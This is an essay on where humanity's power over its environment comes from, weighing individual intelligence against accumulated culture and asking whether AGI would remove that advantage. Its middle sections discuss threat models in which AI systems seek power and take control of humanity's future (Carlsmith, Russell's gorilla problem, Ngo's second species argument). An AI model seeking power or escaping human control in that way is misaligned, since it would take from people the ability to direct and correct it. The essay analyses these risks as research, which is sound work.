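# Where the human advantage over the environment comes from, and whether artificial general intelligence would remove it

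## What the human advantage over the environment is

The "human advantage" is the large gap between humans and every other species in how much they can change their surroundings. People turn forests into fields, dam rivers, and mine metal to build cities for tens of millions of people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the examples of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider (a particle accelerator under the Swiss-French border), and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an open-pit copper mine in Utah. Beavers and termites also build, but nothing they make comes near these in size or variety.

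Researchers disagree about where the human advantage over the environment comes from. Some credit the intelligence of individual people. Others credit culture accumulated over many generations, cooperation and institutions (lasting sets of rules and roles, such as courts, firms and states), the human body, or tools. The disagreement matters in practice now that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), provisionally defined here as an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Other definitions exist, and the choice between them affects the answer to whether AGI would remove the human advantage. If the advantage comes from individual intelligence, an equally intelligent machine might gain the same kind of power, but it might not if the advantage comes from something else.

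### How large the advantage is

*Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems* (Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues, 2025) divides the world's land outside Antarctica into small squares and scores each one for 16 human pressures, such as housing, crops, mines, roads and reservoirs. The score for each pressure is the share of the square it occupies multiplied by an intensity between 0 and 1. Housing has an intensity of 0.85, and a field that bears one crop a year has 0.39. The scores combine into a total, H = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂)…, which stays below 1 however many pressures overlap. A square half under housing (0.425) and a quarter under single-crop fields (about 0.098) has a total of 0.48. Around 2022, 10% of the land was highly modified, 20% moderately, 27% slightly and 43% very little.

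That 43% can include land that people have changed, because Theobald and colleagues did not count hunting or traditional practices such as shifting cultivation. A forest can score close to zero even if hunters killed off its large animals long ago.

According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), people make up 36% of the total weight of the world's mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, 5%. Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The wild figure is the least certain because it relies on population counts for roughly 6% of land species and a statistical model for the others, but no reasonable change in the assumptions raises the wild share to 10%.

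Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, multiplied the weight of each kind of animal by the distance it travels in a year. Human travel came to more than 40 times the total for wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods, and human walking alone came to about six times that total. The total for marine animals is still several times the human one, even though fishing and whaling have cut it by some 60% since 1850.

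Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, added up the mass of concrete, gravel, brick, asphalt, metal, plastic, glass and processed wood in human-made objects still in use. In 1900 it was 3% of the dry mass of all living things. It has since doubled about every 20 years, and the two became equal in 2020, give or take six years, at around 1.1 trillion tonnes. If the water in living things is counted, they become equal in the 2030s instead. Humans make up about 0.01% of living mass.

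Energy use per person can be compared over a much longer period. *Extra-metabolic energy use and the rise in human hyper-density* puts hunter-gatherers at about 120 watts, the rate at which a human body uses 2,500 kilocalories of food a day, and pre-industrial societies at 600 watts per person. *The Macroecology of Sustainability* gives over 10,000 watts for modern industrial societies, but that figure is for rich countries. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts world supply in 2025 at 72.93 gigajoules per person, or an average of about 2,300 watts, and United States supply at 270.18 gigajoules, or about 8,600 watts. These figures aren't exactly comparable, because the hunter-gatherers' 120 watts leaves out firewood and the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels. But even if firewood doubled the hunter-gatherers' total, the average person today would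 have nearly ten times as much energy available.

These are all measures of impact, which is broader than power. In this report, power means the ability to change one's environment in ways one intends. People raised cattle and built motorways deliberately, whereas warming the oceans was an unintended side effect. The weight of livestock and buildings is therefore fairly good evidence of power. A list of extinct species is weaker evidence, because it may show only that people could kill large animals and did not foresee the consequences.

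### When it appeared

*Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025) recounts that nearly 180 species of large land animal (45 kilograms and up) died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and cave lions. Modern humans were spreading out of Africa over the same period. They had no farms, and their world population may have peaked at half that of present-day London. If they caused the extinctions, small bands with spears and fire were already transforming whole continents.

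Researchers still dispute whether they did. The climate was also changing fast, few sites contain human traces together with the remains of these animals, and two recent modelling studies that Cardini compares reach opposite conclusions, one that climate was the cause and the other that people were. Cardini assumes for the sake of argument that humans played a decisive role, and counts the role as decisive even if hunters only finished off populations that a changing climate had already weakened. The best support for this assumption is that most of these animals had survived earlier ice ages and warm spells. But the island research Cardini cites finds large human effects only in the Holocene, the warm period of roughly the last 12,000 years. Timmermann, Wasay and Raia (2024), in *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, also describe earlier hunter-gatherers as having little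 lasting effect.

Besides the extinctions, the spread of foragers is evidence that the human advantage began early. Foragers settled every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed (the anthropologist Charles Perreault has estimated how much culture sped up that expansion). Living in so many different habitats is an unusual success for one species of large mammal.

What came later was of another order. Farming began in the early Holocene and had become a global phenomenon by somewhere between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. Our World in Data traces the combined weight of land mammals, people included:

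| Date | Land mammals, million tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 years ago | 120, nearly all wild |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 |
| 1850 | 250, about 50 of it wild |
| Today | roughly 1,100, about 2% of it wild |

The total weight of mammals fell by perhaps a quarter during the foragers' period, then grew twelvefold with farming and industry, even as wild mammals continued to decline. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that as late as the 1850s, wild mammals on land and at sea together weighed about as much as people and their animals. The oldest figures deserve little trust. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes the media and campaign groups for repeating them without their uncertainty, and published estimates differ. Our World in Data puts the decline in wild mammals at about 85% over 100,000 years, while Rosenberg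 and colleagues estimate that they weighed ten times as much before the extinctions as they do today, which would make the decline 90%.

The human brain changed little over this time. The *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, from the newsletter Roots of Progress, asserts that early foragers were "no less clever and brave than you or I", but offers no measurement to support this. The speed of the later changes is better evidence. Human-made mass grew from 3% of living mass to 100% in about five generations, which is too short a time for natural selection to change the brain substantially.

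Every explanation has to fit this timing. Better brains alone don't readily explain why tens of thousands of years passed between the settling of the continents and the first furnace. An explanation based on states, markets or engines starts too late to cover foragers, who had none of them.

### Power, capability and intelligence

Much of the argument depends on three words that people often use loosely. Power was defined earlier. Capability is what a person or system can do on a task when given the chance, whether or not they have the means or permission to act in the world. Intelligence is a single mind's ability to reason, plan, learn and solve problems.

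Suppose a brilliant engineer is alone on an island without tools. She reasons as well as she ever did, and with a computer she could still design a good bridge, so her intelligence and capability are intact. But in a year she can only put up a hut and clear a patch of ground. A man of average ability who runs an open-pit mine is less intelligent than she is but has far more power. He gives an order in the morning, and by evening his trucks have moved thousands of tonnes of rock. He couldn't build one of those trucks or refine the diesel in its tank, and he depends on courts he has never visited to enforce the contracts that bring his crew to work.

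The example is invented, but real differences between populations support the same conclusion. According to the Energy Institute's figures, the average American uses about 60 times as much commercially traded energy as the average person in eastern Africa. Energy supply is only a rough measure of power, and the figures exclude the wood that many poor households burn. Even so, a gap that large within one species comes from equipment, wealth and institutions. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

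An AI system can also have capability without power. Tests measure its capability, but it gains power only when somebody connects it to machinery, money, or people who act on what it produces. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from this distinction when they argue that humans can stay in charge.

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" more broadly, for a loose cluster of abilities that includes communicating and cooperating as well as reasoning. It is much easier to agree that intelligence in this sense explains the human advantage, because the definition already includes much of the cooperation that the rival explanation relies on. He says that little depends on the term.

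### What caused it and what sustains it

What caused the human advantage and what sustains it now are separate questions that are easily confused. Coal and oil played no part in the spread of foragers across the continents, but much of the present advantage would disappear without them. Skill at tracking and spearing large animals probably mattered a great deal 40,000 years ago, though no city depends on it today.

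Timmermann and colleagues offer a small mathematical model in which the two questions come apart. It follows a population ρ, its culture c and the resources K of the land it lives on:

- dρ/dt = αρ[1 − ρ/(K(1 + c))]
- dc/dt = −λc + σξρ
- dK/dt = −η(K − K₀) − μρ

In the first line, the population grows at rate α towards a ceiling, which culture raises because people with better techniques get more food from the same land. In the second, culture grows through random innovations (σξ), which come faster in a larger population, and shrinks as the group forgets knowledge at rate λ. In the third, resources recover at rate η towards their natural level K₀ while people use them up at rate μ. Without innovation, culture fades to nothing and the population levels out. Innovation lets the population climb to about 60 times that level before it outgrows its resources and crashes, and the cycle begins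 again.

A lucky innovation can start population growth, but a feedback loop then sustains the population, as people produce culture that in turn supports more people. Passing on knowledge also matters, since average culture and average population both decline when λ rises above 0.01. The parameter values are, by the paper's own account, rather arbitrary, so the model illustrates how such a feedback could work but does not reconstruct what happened.

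A factor can be necessary for the human advantage without explaining the difference between humans and other animals. Miners need oxygen, for example, but so do chimpanzees. To explain the difference, a factor must be something that people have and other animals lack or have much less of, and even then it may not be enough. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice.

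A machine built today starts in a world that already has power grids, libraries and companies, so its power depends on whether it can use whatever sustains the human advantage now. The original cause of that advantage also matters, because it affects how likely AI is to bring a comparable change. If a modest improvement in individual minds was enough to set off everything that followed, another improvement might set off something just as large. If the cause was a slow build-up across many generations, there is less reason to expect one clever system to repeat it.

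### What "removing the advantage" could mean

If AGI arrives, people might lose their monopoly on the advantage, because some AI systems could also reshape the world as they intend. People might be outdone, keeping all the power they have today while AI systems have more. Or people might lose control of their surroundings, so that what happens to the fields, dams and cities no longer depends on what people want.

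People could lose the monopoly without losing control. France didn't lose the ability to build dams when Brazil learned to build them. An argument that people would lose control needs extra premises, for example that the AI systems pursue something people don't want and that people can't stop them from getting it. Carlsmith's report is largely an attempt to supply such premises and assign probabilities to them. He uses "disempowerment" to mean a loss of control imposed on people by systems they can no longer direct, and he leaves open whether humans should keep power in every circumstance.

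Being outdone is closer to losing control, but it is not the same thing. Chimpanzees kept all their abilities, including climbing and foraging, when humans appeared, but whether their forest stands now depends largely on people, who also have uses for the land. Carlsmith points out an obvious weakness in this comparison, which is that people have a say in how they build AI, while chimpanzees had none in how humans turned out.

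People also differ greatly in how much of this advantage they hold. A handful of governments or companies could direct very powerful AI systems and keep control of the physical world while everyone else had less say in it. Humanity as a whole would still have its advantage, but most people would have lost their share of it.

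## The view that intelligence is the source

Many people who expect AI to overtake humanity believe that the human advantage came from human minds. The fullest scientific version of that belief comes from evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. In that version, language and cooperation matter nearly as much as cleverness.

### The cognitive niche

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they survive by reasoning out solutions to local problems. Pinker sets out and extends their argument in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Except for fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that does better if it keeps that part. Prey animals therefore evolve speed, armour and stealth, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, such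 as livers that break down the poisons. Both sides improve slowly, because each improvement has to arise by mutation and spread over generations.

People can find better ways to exploit other species within an afternoon. A hunter who understands roughly how an animal behaves can design a trap, watch it fail and change it, while the animal has only the defences it inherited. Foragers also soak, ferment and cook plants to remove toxins, and they extract poisons and medicines from other species.

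Pinker's main example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Armadillos live in long burrows several feet down. The hunters recognise an active burrow by a cloud of insects that appears nowhere else, and fan smoke into it from slow-burning old termite nests. When they see smoke leaking from other entrances, they plug them with earth. They then put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, they dug several holes and found nothing, so a hunter knotted the end of a long vine, fed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot knocking underground, dug at that spot and found the armadillo.

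One man thought of using the vine, but the use of termite nests as fuel and the meaning of the insects were probably old knowledge, and the hunt needed several people who could talk to one another. Pinker acknowledges that the reasoning was partly inherited and partly improvised, so the example can't show how much individual intelligence contributed to the catch.

Cosmides and Tooby define the improvised part more exactly in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. A system has "dedicated intelligence" if it is well designed for a fixed set of problems. A bat's sonar has it, and so does a desert ant that wanders looking for food and then walks straight home. "Improvisational intelligence" requires components designed to exploit temporary or novel local conditions, such as the layout of a particular burrow.

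Cosmides and Tooby think the mind contains many dedicated programs, for learning grammar, finding the way, choosing a mate and so on. They think these programs produce much of intelligent human behaviour, and that people don't improvise most of what they do. Improvisation might come from bundling many such programs together and adding a "scope syntax", which regulates how the mind uses information that holds only in some circumstances. For example, a hunter who learns that a river is low this week needs to act on that today without concluding that the river is always low. Cosmides and Tooby consider the existence of improvisational intelligence a deep puzzle and reject the common assumption that it is easy to design.

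Improvisation by itself would help only one person at a time. Pinker argues that know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the other two more valuable. Teaching someone to fish takes little effort and leaves both of you able to do it, whereas a fish you give away is gone. Help that takes little from the giver and greatly benefits the receiver is what allows cooperation to evolve between unrelated people. Cooperation also makes talking worthwhile, since nobody gains by telling useful things to an enemy.

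Some of the evidence fits this view well. Pinker cites data from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan on men in foraging societies, who eat more than they bring in until the age of 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays close to that until 45 and declines gently until 65. Hunting therefore seems to take years to learn, though the data don't separate what a man works out for himself from what others teach him. Across animal species, intelligence is also associated with larger groups, meat-eating and longer childhoods. But *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) points out that group living can reduce the need for cognition as well as increase it, because companions resolve some of the uncertainty an animal would otherwise have to resolve itself.

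The genetic evidence has held up less well. Pinker predicted that many genes affecting intelligence, language or sociality would show signs of natural selection in the human line. FOXP2, a gene whose mutations impair speech, was an early example in his favor. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no sign of recent selection on it in a more diverse sample of people. Their result weakens that example but doesn't settle whether the wider prediction is correct.

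Pinker also has to explain how minds that evolved for foraging, such as hunting armadillos, can build particle accelerators. His explanation is "metaphorical abstraction", in which people reuse their mental equipment for space and force to think about other subjects. English speakers say that an inheritance went to Fred much as they say that a messenger went to Istanbul. In both cases, they can infer that what went to a new owner or place is no longer with the old one. With enough of this reuse, people can reason about variables and causes in general, and so do science.

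This explains how a forager's brain could learn physics, but not why physics took so long to develop. Pinker treats science, organisations and mass media as the same three abilities on a larger scale, and sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond ordinary history. This is the weakest part of the theory as an account of the whole human advantage, because most of the growth in that advantage came long after the human brain evolved.

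### From gorillas to machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the AI version of the argument the "gorilla problem". Humans and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes, as Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, notes, and gorillas are much the stronger of the two. Yet in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that what happens to gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Written out in full, the argument is:

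1. People have far more control over what happens to gorillas than gorillas have over what happens to people.
2. The reason is that people are more intelligent.
3. It is possible to build a system that is much more intelligent than people.
4. Greater intelligence would give that system more power than people have.
5. What happens to people would then depend on the system.

Russell's argument in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* starts from Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell reasons that human power over the world comes from intelligence, so systems more intelligent than people will be more powerful, and people can't retain power over them forever. According to The Next Web, he asks whether humans can keep both their supremacy and their autonomy.

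Few people dispute the first premise. To support the third, Carlsmith compares brains with computers. Neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences make it unlikely that the human brain is anywhere near the limit of intelligence, though they don't measure how much smarter a machine could be, since a chip cycle isn't equivalent to a thought.

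The second premise is harder to support. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an essay that predates the book of the same name, argues for it by pointing out that every invention, idea and theory has passed through a human mind. He also credits brains with complex social organisation and accumulated technical progress. On this account, culture and institutions are products of intelligence, not competing explanations of the human advantage. But this shows only that brains are necessary. Inventions might have multiplied because there were more people, or because they were in closer contact, without any individual becoming cleverer.

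The conclusion also doesn't cover what goals the system would have. AI researcher Richard Ngo included them in his 2020 version, which he calls the "second species argument". It has four steps: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the systems will end up in control of humanity's future.

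### What "intelligence" has to mean

The argument works only if "intelligence" means the same thing in the second premise as in the fourth. If the word means the reasoning of a single mind, it is doubtful that intelligence explains human control over gorillas. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post, suggests that language might account for the human lead even if people were innately no more intelligent than other primates. Another reason for doubt is that European explorers starved in places where local people lived well.

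The second premise is safer if "intelligence" is given a broader meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks of intelligence as "optimization power", the ability to steer the world efficiently towards preferred outcomes in many fields. This meaning makes the fourth premise close to true by definition. But it also makes it much harder to show that anyone has built a system with this kind of intelligence, because a model that answers every exam question correctly might still be poor at steering the world.

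Russell's usage is somewhat narrower. In a New York Times essay excerpted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), he describes machines that draw on more information and look further into the future than people can. He writes that the more intelligent a machine is, the more likely it is to complete its objective. That is plausible where poor decisions are the obstacle, but less so where the obstacle is a lack of resources, since even a general with perfect foresight would lose without an army.

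Bostrom and Ngo both use broad definitions. In *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch interviews Bostrom and quotes his working definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Both definitions include persuasion and organising as well as mathematics, so they cover more of what made humans powerful than an IQ test does, but a machine would also have to do more to meet them.

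Carlsmith is the most careful of these writers. He uses "intelligence" broadly, to include communicating and cooperating, and says that these abilities, combined with the culture and technology people inherit and create, let people transform the world collectively. He deliberately excludes "optimization power" and "achieving objectives" from his meaning of "more intelligent", so that a more intelligent system isn't more powerful by definition. He accepts that intelligence may not be the best explanation of human control, even with culture included, and that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology. But AI agents could also form groups and use technology. He concludes only that building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire".

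Carlsmith's formal argument is about systems with particular abilities, rather than intelligence in general. These systems outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people. In 2021 he put the probability of such systems causing an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He stresses that these are personal estimates. Focusing on particular tasks improves the argument whether or not the estimates are right, because we can ask how much power comes from doing each task better.

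### Why the smartest people don't rule the rest

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta at the time, disputed the fourth premise in a 2023 Twitter post. Even among humans, he wrote, "it's not the smartest among us who dominate the others". Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are.

The studies largely support him. In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled research that had followed people over many years and found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence test scores and later income. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with the other, which is about 4% for test scores and income. In 2004 Timothy Judge and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, or about 7% of the variation, after correcting for imperfect tests and for samples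 that covered only part of the range.

According to rough figures cited in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), someone with an IQ of 130, which is higher than about 98% of people's, earns between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected representatives are also smarter than average, but only slightly. Income and office are imperfect measures of power, and wider influence is harder to measure. Grace's evidence on that is informal, for example that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

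The usual reply is that people are too much alike for us to learn much about machines from these numbers. Yudkowsky pictures a scale of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, with chimpanzees and mice well below them and much room above. There is some statistical support for this reply, because a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities barely varies. If ability and income have a correlation r of 0.2, the variance in income due to ability is r²/(1 − r²), or about 0.042, times the variance due to everything else. If people's abilities were spread ten times as widely and nothing else changed, that ratio would be a hundred times larger, at about 4.2, and the correlation would be √(4.2/5.2), or about 0.9.

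This calculation assumes that each additional unit of ability brings as much benefit as the last, but nobody knows whether it would. The evidence across species is mixed. Humans control what happens to gorillas, but elephants, as Grace says, have no obvious control over gnats.

Grace also disputes that the human range is narrow. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random, according to guesses on a chess forum. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. For a gap of 2,000 points, that is about one point in 100,000 games. Grace notes that computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion only in 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

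The chess example is not a full rebuttal of Yudkowsky, because his claim is about general ability and a grandmaster's lead owes a lot to practice. The example is also favorable to his view in one respect, since chess players start with equal pieces and the better player nearly always wins if the gap in skill is large. In most of life, people start with very unequal amounts of money, trust, allies and legal standing, and the evidence from humans suggests that these usually matter more than the differences in intelligence among people. Grace says she knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh such advantages.

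The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, and Grace points out that it took this much work even with the help of John von Neumann, who was legendary for his brilliance. This suggests that a single system a little smarter than von Neumann would speed up some projects but would not replace the society around it. We can't infer from data on people what a million such systems would do, or what one would do if it were as far ahead of von Neumann as he was of a chimpanzee.

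LeCun also argues that the drive to dominate comes from evolution in social species. He says that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not. If the drive is separate from intelligence, designers can leave it out. He is right that intelligence doesn't supply the motive by itself, and Ngo's argument has a separate step for goals. But a system could seek power without that drive, because power is useful for almost any ambitious objective, including one that people gave it. This is Carlsmith's central hypothesis about AI systems that make plans, and LeCun's animal examples don't address it.

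### Whether intelligence lasts

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) accepts that humans dominate the planet but doubts that general intelligence is a lasting advantage. The British Psychological Society's *What's so great about human intelligence?* raises a similar doubt about causal reasoning, which enabled people to build weapons of mass destruction and the industry behind climate change.

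Klotz begins by comparing how long different forms of life have survived. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs, which lack general intelligence, have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long. But this compares one species with a group of related species. Mammals, the group that includes humans, go back around 200 million years. Klotz concedes that he is also comparing humans with survivors, since many unintelligent lineages died out.

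His evidence on brain size is better. Birds with larger brains have lower death rates. Among mammals, however, species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. A big brain can therefore help an individual survive while putting its species at risk. Humans have avoided this problem so far, with eight billion people alive. It would hardly apply to AI systems, which Carlsmith notes are much easier to duplicate than brains.

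Klotz then turns to mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and lived in burrows or water. Palaeontologists have not identified intelligence as a factor in survival. But no animal then alive could have foreseen the impact, so the comparison is only among animals without general intelligence. Klotz acknowledges this and calls the idea of a species that prevents such a disaster speculative. It became less speculative in 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit.

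The more serious worry is about dangers that people have created, including nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. This is doubtful because cyanobacteria, one of his own examples of success, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which many geologists think poisoned much of the life of the time and helped to freeze the planet. The cyanobacteria survived, as humans have so far. Because humans are the only generally intelligent species available to study, nobody can calculate how often intelligence leads to extinction.

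Even if Klotz is right, intelligence could still be the source of human power. A species can destroy itself with nuclear weapons only if it can make them, so his argument assumes that humans have that power. He disputes the further belief that power makes a species safe.

Klotz expects even a well-aligned AGI, one that pursues the goals people intend, to have the same weakness, because it could change the world faster than anyone could predict the results. That depends on whether foresight grows more slowly than the ability to do damage. Russell's definition of intelligence includes looking further ahead, so a more intelligent system might also be better at avoiding disasters. If foresight fell behind, AGI could end the human advantage by helping people destroy themselves, without any machine taking their place.

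## The view that accumulated culture is the source

People are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at working out causes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept this but deny that it explains how humans came to live almost everywhere. They argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. People survive by social learning, acquiring knowledge or skill from others, and each generation adds small improvements to what it received. Over many generations this produces cumulative culture, a stock of techniques that no individual could have invented alone.

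Supporters of the cognitive niche also give teaching and language a large role. The two sides disagree about what mainly causes techniques to improve, and about whether anyone has to understand a technique for it to improve.

### What an Arctic forager has to know

The main example in *The cultural niche* is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, whose tools were simple compared with those of foragers in coastal Alaska or Greenland. Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island in November. The winter months there average between −25 and −35 °C, and it is windy.

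You would need clothes first. The best parkas were made of caribou hide, because caribou hairs are full of air and insulate better than seal or polar bear fur. The caribou had to be killed in autumn, when their fur is the right thickness. Inuit women stretched, scraped and moistened the hides until they were pliable, then sewed them with thread twisted from caribou sinew, using bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They sewed boots with a complicated double stitch that kept water out. Winter footwear had five layers.

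The shelters were domed snow houses about three metres high, with an entrance tunnel below floor level to hold in the heat. Skins hung inside kept the snow walls near freezing while the room reached 10 to 20 °C. There were no trees for firewood, so soapstone lamps burning seal fat on a moss wick provided heat and light.

Getting the seal took more knowledge. Seals keep several breathing holes open in the sea ice, and a hunter would smell a hole to check that it was in use, then feel out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of it with snow again, laid a bit of down over the remaining gap and waited in the dark without moving, sometimes for hours. When the down stirred, he struck with a harpoon whose detachable head was tied to a line. For caribou he needed a powerful bow, but the only wood was driftwood, mostly spruce, which makes poor bows. The Inuit made their bows short,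 wide and thin, curved them backwards, and lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the strain. People elsewhere glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that would hold in the damp and cold.

Kayaks, dog sleds and sun goggles would each need a similar description, and an anthropologist's book on hunting in northern Alaska has four chapters on ice alone. A long list doesn't prove that a clever person couldn't work it all out, so Boyd and colleagues look for evidence in two kinds of natural experiment.

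### Lost explorers and lost kayaks

Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain in 1845 to look for the North West Passage, with two ships, a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived there in 1903 and stayed two winters. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and became the first to sail the whole passage.

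The two expeditions differed in size as well as in their willingness to learn. Franklin had 129 men and Amundsen had six companions, and an island that feeds scattered families of hunters may not feed a hundred sick sailors, whatever they know. But many other explorers have been stranded, and Boyd and colleagues observe that those who survived often did so because local people took them in. Such cases are good evidence that intelligence alone won't let a newcomer cope, but weaker evidence against Pinker, who never claimed that one mind could do it alone. An AI system trained on what people have written starts out closer to Amundsen's position than to Franklin's.

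The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they already knew their habitat. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people, and the survivors buried their belongings with them, as custom required. Explorers who wintered with the group in 1853 and 1861 found that it had no kayaks, no bows and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Its snow houses lacked the usual long entrance. The Polar Inuit couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the Arctic char that filled the local streams. They remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them.

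Around 1862, some Inuit from Baffin Island reached the Polar Inuit, who immediately took up the tools they had lost. The Polar Inuit population had been falling but began to grow. The kayaks they were building around 1900 resembled the large, broad boats of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland, so they had probably learned the design from the newcomers.

They adopted the tools immediately, so it is hard to believe that they had given them up as useless. It is less clear how far the case shows a limit on invention. The epidemic left a very small group with little time for experiments, and we can't infer from 40 years without a kayak what would have happened in 200.

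### Why cheap copying is not enough

Boyd and colleagues think Pinker's allies are mistaken about how learning from others helps. The allies argue that one person does the hard work of making a discovery, everyone else learns it with little effort, and discoveries accumulate. Boyd and colleagues' objection is easiest to see with invented numbers.

Suppose a good technique gives a benefit of 10, but working it out for yourself uses up 3, leaving 7. Copying uses up nothing. While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who has recently worked the technique out, so they get close to 10, and natural selection favours copying. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, and some of what they copy is out of date because the environment has changed or people have moved. Copying keeps spreading until copiers get the right technique only 70% of the time, when they also average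 7. The population is then exactly as well off as it was before anyone copied. Boyd and colleagues compare copiers to students who cheat on a test, because they gain individually but add nothing to what the group knows.

Copying raises the average only if it also helps the population find better techniques. One way is for people to copy only when they lack clear evidence of their own. A hunter who sees which colour of ice gives way after a thaw can rely on what he saw, and everyone who wasn't there can copy him. People can also make small changes to a design they inherited. This is much easier than starting from nothing, because about half of all small random changes to a mediocre bow will improve it, while most large ones will ruin it.

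Most surprisingly, tools can improve when people hardly understand how they work. A young man sees that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different sinew plait. The young man copies all three features because he doesn't know that only the plait makes it shoot further. Someone else then combines the plait with a better bow shape from another village, and the result may be the best bow anyone has made, although nobody had a new idea.

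Real inventions tend to combine causal reasoning with accident and copying. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters couldn't fire them from kayaks, because the boat veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, made it badly, and hid their crude versions below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to steady the kayak well enough to shoot from, and other hunters refined the keel over the next 50 years. Reimer was certainly reasoning about causes, but the step that made the device work was an accident, and the device spread because people had copied a successful man.

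If Pinker's side is right, people who use a good technique should usually understand why it works, since they pass on that understanding. Boyd and colleagues expect that they often won't. Their best example comes from Fiji, where pregnant and nursing women avoid certain marine species that can carry dangerous toxins. The women share the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them, and they seem to learn the taboos by copying prestigious women. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) adds Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and is made safe by long soaking and toasting. The tradition protects a cook better than her own judgement would, because she would notice nothing wrong if she took a short cut. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years.

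These examples show that a useful practice can survive without anyone understanding it, but they can't show how it began, since whoever first soaked manioc may have had a reason. The examples are also selected, and the same habit of trust preserves bad practices. As Boyd and colleagues acknowledge, a species that adopts what it can't check for itself will also adopt false or harmful beliefs, provided they aren't obviously so.

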